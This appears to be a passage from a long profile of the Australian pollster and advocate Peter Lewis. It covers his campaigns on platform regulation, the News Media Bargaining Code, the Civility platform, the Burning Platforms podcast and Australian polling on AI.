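In 2024 the government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, with safety testing, transparency and accountability requirements. By the end of 2025 it had dropped them. *Australia*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, describes heavy lobbying by Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and their industry associations, who warned that regulation would reduce the country's growth. SOMO criticises these companies and relied partly on unnamed researchers, so it may overstate the lobbying's effect.

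Privacy law changed a little more. In 2023, after a review that had started in 2020, the government agreed to give people more information about automated decisions and a way to sue, but refused them a right to opt out of targeted advertising. Other groups with similar concerns responded to the AI consultation, including Digital Rights Watch, whose position Floreani (2023) summarised in *Submission*. Nothing in either outcome can be traced to Guiao's paper.

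### On the same side as Murdoch

The centre's most prominent fight was over the News Media Bargaining Code. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, reported in 2019 that news outlets depended on Google and Facebook for readers and so could not negotiate a fair price for their work. Its draft code required the two companies to negotiate payments with Australian publishers, share data about news readers and give notice of algorithm changes. The companies replied that they earned much less from news than the ACCC thought and already gave publishers more in return.

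Facebook threatened to block news in Australia, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Lewis argued that the threats showed how dangerous it was to rely on two companies. He told iStart, in *Imagine life without Google*, that Australians should never be "held hostage to their commercial interests".

On 18 February 2021, days before the final vote, Facebook carried out its threat to block news. It also blocked pages belonging to state health departments, the weather bureau and domestic violence services. The government amended the bill within a week, and Facebook restored the news. The final law let the platforms make their own deals with publishers and gave them 30 days' notice before the government could force them to negotiate.

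The campaign put Lewis on an "unexpected unity ticket with Rupert Murdoch", according to Time for Trust's podcast interview *Peter Lewis on building trust by improving the public square*. Murdoch's company owns many Australian newspapers, including *The Daily Telegraph*, where Lewis had once worked, so it stood to receive a large share of the payments. Lewis said he supported the law because Facebook was an advertising monopoly and should compensate public interest journalism for content that drew people to its platform. Guardian Australia, which published his column and Essential's poll, was also a news business with a financial interest in the law. Later that year Lewis found another unlikely ally in Barnaby Joyce, the Coalition's deputy prime minister, when the centre turned Joyce's proposal for a review of Facebook's effect on public health into a call for a royal commission.

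Over the next three years, Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid Australian publishers hundreds of millions of dollars. But the code left the choice of partners largely to the platforms, and Facebook refused to deal with SBS or The Conversation. Lewis urged the government to use its power to bring Facebook under the code, but the government never did. The code was the closest the centre came to a victory in its four years, but the ACCC had recommended it before the centre existed, and the country's largest publishers were lobbying for it. At most, the centre helped make the case that the code was about more than the publishers' profits.

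### A public alternative to Facebook

Regulating Facebook would still leave public debate on its platform, and in October 2020 the centre had proposed a more radical answer. The Australia Institute's *Tech-xit* (2020), a report by Guiao, examined what would happen if the two companies left. He recommended capping the number of government contracts that any one technology company could hold, and creating a publicly owned social network, run by the ABC, that would not track its users or sell their data. ABC Online would add user profiles, groups, chat and discussion.

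*The Public Square Project*, published in November 2021, broadened that idea into an argument that democracy needs a place where people share ideas and settle differences. Much of that place had moved onto commercial platforms, which depend on keeping people's attention and so reward anger and division. The news block had shown that a company could also close the space whenever it suited. In Booktopia's *Read a Q&A with Peter Lewis and Jordan Guiao* (2021), the book's editors conclude that the country should build digital systems for the public good, with limits on how long data is kept and on its use for other purposes.

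An article in The Conversation had already set out practical objections to the proposed ABC social network. The broadcaster had just cut A$84 million from its budget and lost more than 200 staff, while Twitter had raised about US$1.5 billion from investors. The ABC had closed its own comment sections and forums, largely because moderating them cost too much, and even the big platforms were failing to remove illegal content at scale. Commercial rivals would also accuse the ABC of crowding them out. The article did not mention what may be the hardest problem, that people join the networks their friends already use.

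Public ownership would not resolve privacy concerns either. The editors cited pandemic contact tracing as an example of data collection with clear public benefits, but a few months earlier the centre had warned about reports that police in several states had used official check-in app data for routine law enforcement. A public network, which no Australian government has tried to build, would need legal limits on the government as strict as any that Lewis wanted for Facebook.

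## The Centre of the Public Square and his present roles

### From the Australia Institute to Per Capita

Lewis and Guiao opened the Centre of the Public Square at Per Capita on 12 December 2023. In their launch statement, *The Centre of the Public Square* (Per Capita, 2023), they thanked the Australia Institute for supporting the Centre for Responsible Technology and thanked Emma Dawson and her Per Capita colleagues for "offering us a home". Lewis signed as convenor and Guiao as responsible technology director.

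Burning Platforms, the podcast on the politics of technology that Lewis hosts, moved with them to Per Capita. Per Capita also took over the old episodes, and the notes to one from June 2022 now credit the Centre of the Public Square, which opened eighteen months later. The centre's main idea was also older, as "rebuilding the public square" was one of four policy areas that the Australia Institute announced in 2019. The Australia Institute's page *Centre for Responsible Technology*, which marks that centre as defunct, still lists its research papers, ending with Guiao's 2023 submission on AI. The launch statement does not mention other staff, funding or a reason for the change.

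Lewis and Guiao took a podcast with them to the new centre, but they planned to do more than the Centre for Responsible Technology, which had mostly written papers and submissions. They would still argue for policies, including more control over personal data and a "right to be forgotten", but they also wanted to run pilot projects that tested better ways for citizens to take part in politics. In the long term they hoped to build an online platform with a self-sustaining community. The old centre had asked the government in 2020 to pay for a public alternative to Facebook, and Lewis now meant to build something much smaller himself.

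### The Voice referendum and the Civility Manifesto

Two months before the launch, Australians voted on whether to amend the constitution to create the Voice, a body that would advise parliament and the government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. About 60% voted no. Lewis had worked with Yes23, the main campaign in favour.

He and Guiao blamed the referendum defeat on the social media business model, which rewards whatever angers people or confirms their prejudices. They wrote that "a community consensus was rendered impotent by the power of the algorithms".

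The account of the business model is reasonable, but it does not explain the referendum result. The Coalition campaigned against the Voice, and no Australian referendum has passed without the support of both major parties. In 2017, when Facebook was already dominant, nearly 62% of respondents to a national postal survey supported same-sex marriage. Algorithms may have made the Voice debate nastier without deciding it, and blaming them is convenient for Lewis, who worked on the losing side.

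Lewis has also drawn a lesson about trust from the referendum. Time for Trust, the University of Sydney podcast that interviewed him about the public square, says he has written extensively on how trust relates to taking part in public life, and distrust to disengagement. If people who distrust institutions stop listening to them, campaigns run by institutions will mostly reach those who already agree. This lesson is more useful to campaigners than the one about algorithms, because they can do something about distrust.

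In July 2024 Lewis set out his wider argument in the Civility Manifesto, which he launched at the John Cain Lunch. According to Per Capita's *Rebuilding the Public Square Live*, he argued that media, politics and digital platforms "have conspired" to create a public debate driven by conflict and anger, with truth and context pushed aside. "Conspired" goes too far, because conflict brings readers to news sites, attention to politicians and screen time to platforms, so all three can make debate worse without coordinating. But the manifesto spreads the blame more fairly than the launch statement did, and its criticism covers two trades that Lewis practises himself.

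In Per Capita's *Rebuilding the Public Square, with Peter Lewis* (2024), Lewis's remedies were limits on the power of big technology companies, privacy reform, and new forms of civic engagement that start from "points of connection" and give citizens real power. Every Australian Counts is a good model for this engagement because it united people who all stood to gain from one scheme, whereas Your Rights at Work is a poor one because it needed an opponent and won by turning voters against the government. Starting from points of connection can help people who want similar things without knowing it, but it helps less when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a pay dispute.

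### How Civility works

The Civility platform predates both the manifesto and the centre. Lewis introduced it on his podcast in June 2022 with its co-founder, Nicholas Davis (Per Capita, *Introducing 'Civility'*, 2022). Davis is now co-director of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Per Capita describes Civility as "a collaborative engagement platform for advocacy campaigns".

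The launch statement describes the kind of discussion Lewis wanted, in which an organisation brings the people affected by an issue into a shared online space. They learn from each other, ask questions and contribute to the organisation's work, and some later lead discussions in their own communities. A social media feed, by contrast, has no common task, and software selects what each person sees.

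Citizens' juries are an older method with aims similar to Civility's. The organisers choose a jury's members by lottery so that they resemble the population. The members hear from experts who disagree, then write recommendations, and the body that set up the jury usually promises a public reply. Per Capita's descriptions of Civility contain no comparable rules on who takes part, who moderates or what the host must do with the outcome. Such rules matter more when the host is a campaign, because it already knows what it wants, and participants have very little power if it can ignore what they say.

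The centre's first project, with the Australian Disability Dialogue, was to bring NDIS participants, their families and academics into a "safe, shared collaborative space". In his July 2024 talk, Lewis argued that the tools for a more collaborative politics already exist, citing the disability sector, Yes23, renewable energy and the introduction of AI as examples. Per Capita's account of the talk gives no participant numbers or results for any of them, and the Yes23 campaign lost the referendum. A fair test would measure people's views before and after a discussion, compare them with similar people who only read the background material, and record whether the host changed its plans.

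The platform's public side is a forum called the Democracy Sandpit. Since June 2025 the podcast's notes have included an invitation to continue each discussion there. The forum's web address shows that it runs on Bettermode, commercial software for hosting online communities, which avoids much of the cost of building a network from nothing. But a forum that recruits from a technology policy podcast will mostly attract people who already follow politics, and the angry and disengaged citizens Lewis worries about are unlikely to join.

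Essential's poll has covered the same concerns. In January 2026, the month after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach, Essential Research's *Essential Report Disclosure Statement Full Questionnaire* (2026) included questions on whether Australians "seek to understand the views of others" and assume that other people have good intentions. Respondents also rated themselves on these qualities. Comparing the answers can show whether people think they are more civil than other Australians, but it doesn't measure how civil they are.

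### Burning Platforms

Burning Platforms is the centre's most regular output, with an episode of about an hour normally appearing every fortnight. Lewis's regular panellists are Lizzie O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch and Dan Stinton, chief executive of HealthEngine, an online health company. Neither comes from the large companies the panel criticises. The panellists in the June 2022 episode were David Swan, technology editor of *The Australian*, and Samantha Floreani of Digital Rights Watch.

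AI took up much of the programme in 2025, according to the episode notes in Per Capita's *Burning Platforms*. Several episodes were about work and ownership. Clay Jacobson, who directed the Australian film *Kenny*, discussed how AI was changing film-making. The computer scientist Toby Walsh explained how people were resisting AI companies that train on others' work, including by data poisoning, in which creators alter their material so that it damages a model trained on it. Another episode covered how criminals use AI in financial scams and how the banks try to avoid paying for the losses.

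Other guests came from government and policy. Julie Inman-Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, appeared in May, and Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, in June. In July Johanna Weaver of the Tech Policy Design Institute discussed whether Australia could help to shape technology that neither the United States nor China controlled. Lewis had hoped for this in 2021, when he wanted Australians to become "the Danes of AI". Days before the May 2025 election, the panel asked why the campaign had included so little discussion of technology, and whether that was bad.

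The first episode of 2026, on 28 January, was about existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The guest was Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation that campaigns on such risks. Per Capita's *Long Game with Greg Sadler* (2026) described the danger as "not just AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental tasks). The panel then discussed the Grok chatbot, ChatGPT's move into health and a pledge on AI by the music site Bandcamp.

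Lewis may not share Sadler's views, but inviting him is a change from 2023, when Guiao dismissed such predictions as hype in a submission for the old centre.

Per Capita was still producing the podcast in February 2026. On 24 February it released *Orgy of Opportunity with Prof Nicholas Davis* (2026), in which Davis and O'Shea gave first-hand accounts of an international AI summit in Delhi. The panel also discussed new workplace laws in New South Wales, described in the episode notes as world-leading.

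### Who should decide how AI is used

Lewis explains most fully what he wants from AI in the 2023 launch statement, where he and Guiao rely on *Power and Progress*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The book argues that new technology has made most people better off only when workers and citizens had enough power to influence how it was used and to claim a share of the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson want engineers to aim for "machine usefulness", meaning tools that help people do more, instead of machines that imitate and replace them.

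Lewis and Guiao feared that generative AI would become another wave of technology built for surveillance and automation. They thought it would make work more productive only if the people who had to use it could intervene collectively. This view resembles a trade union's approach to new machinery and is consistent with the rest of Lewis's career.

He has since applied the argument to politics. In September 2025 he gave a talk to Policy Hive, a network for people starting careers in policy. Per Capita's *How Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025) describes the talk as covering AI in both industry and politics. In his *Time for Trust* interview he also discussed how AI was challenging people's understanding of trust and truth.

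The federal government wants Australians to use AI sooner. *Understanding Australians' reactions to artificial intelligence*, by the research company Verian, describes current policy as an effort to "responsibly accelerate" adoption. It cites the National AI Plan of 2025, and the national framework and Office of AI that the government proposed in 2026. The economic case is that AI lets people produce more per hour, so a country that adopts it slowly gives up income that could pay for higher wages and public services. The government also says it wants to balance these benefits against the risks.

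Like the government, Lewis wants higher productivity. They disagree mainly about who gets a say before an employer installs AI. Nurses or shop workers often know which parts of a job a tool could improve and which it would ruin, so consulting them may prevent expensive mistakes. But workers who expect AI to replace them have good reason to delay it even when it works well. Employers, in turn, may be tempted to buy a system because it cuts the wage bill, even if customers get worse service. A formal role for workers makes more sense where the employer can't easily see the harm a bad system does or isn't affected by it.

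In December 2025, Lewis and two reporters discussed the ban on social media for under-16s, which took effect that week. Guardian Australia's *Guardian Essential report* (2025) says they also considered criticism that the government's technology measures were "more performative than substantive" as AI spread. The report does not attribute that criticism to Lewis, though he had made similar complaints at the old centre.

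### What Essential found about fear of AI

In November 2025 Essential Research reported that 67% of respondents were concerned about the development of self-aware AI. It interviewed 1,020 people between 19 and 24 November, and the effective sample size after weighting was 873. If the sample was as good as a random one, the margin of error for the 67% result was about 3.1 points, so the true figure was probably between 64% and 70%.

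In the same report, 45% thought the world would be unable to prevent dangerous global warming. These two numbers don't show that Australians fear AI more than climate change, because the AI question measured concern and the climate question measured expectations. Someone who is optimistic about climate policy may still be very worried about the climate. The AI question also combined several fears. Some respondents may have imagined a machine that turns on people, and others a machine that suffers.

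Other surveys support the finding that Australians are wary of AI. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% said the risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024, while 34% said the reverse. ANU's *Australians rate AI, economic crisis and disinformation as leading security threats* drew on two surveys of more than 12,000 people in total, who rated the use of AI as a weapon the most serious of 15 possible threats to national security over the next decade. This ranking covers only security threats, and the AI item concerns what people might do with AI, not whether AI becomes self-aware.

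These results support Lewis's case for regulation and pose a problem for a government that wants faster adoption. They provide much less evidence of which rules people would accept. Some of the harm is also more ordinary than the Essential question suggests. Verian found that over a quarter of Australians who had used AI companion apps felt the app had encouraged emotional dependence.

### His roles in December 2026

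Lewis is best described as executive director and co-owner of Essential and convenor of Per Capita's Centre of the Public Square. He also founded Civility with Davis, hosts Burning Platforms and has an honorary post at the University of Sydney, whose *Time for Trust podcast series* lists him as an honorary associate among its guest speakers. Terry Flew, the professor who presents that series, was a guest on Burning Platforms in March 2025. The table gives the latest evidence for each role, with its date where the source has one.

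| Role | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director, Essential | December 2025 | Guardian Australia |
| Convenor, Centre of the Public Square | September 2025 | Per Capita |
| Board member, Per Capita | July 2024 | Per Capita |
| Founder, Civility | September 2025 | Per Capita |
| Panellist, Burning Platforms | February 2026 | Per Capita |
| Honorary associate, University of Sydney | Undated | University of Sydney |

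Two biographies contradict parts of this. The International Institute of Communications heads its profile "Executive Director, Per Capita", but in the text it describes him only as the founder of Per Capita's centre and the owner and director of Essential. The heading almost certainly combines his Essential title with Per Capita's name by mistake. In an undated profile, Per Capita calls him executive director of Essential and a "fellow" of the centre. Every dated Per Capita page that gives him a title at the centre, from 2023 to 2025, calls him its convenor. He may have become a fellow since, or Per Capita may use both titles.

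Essential's poll was still running in July 2026, when Essential Research named PureProfile as the supplier of its online panel. QuestionPro had supplied the panel in January. The poll has become less frequent, appearing about once a month between July 2025 and January 2026 instead of every fortnight.

Lewis's roles overlap most awkwardly at Per Capita. He convenes a centre at the think tank and was on its board in 2024, and its podcast directs listeners to a forum on Civility, the platform he founded. Per Capita discloses these connections in its biographies. But if Civility charges the campaigns that use it, Per Capita is promoting the business of someone who has helped govern the think tank.
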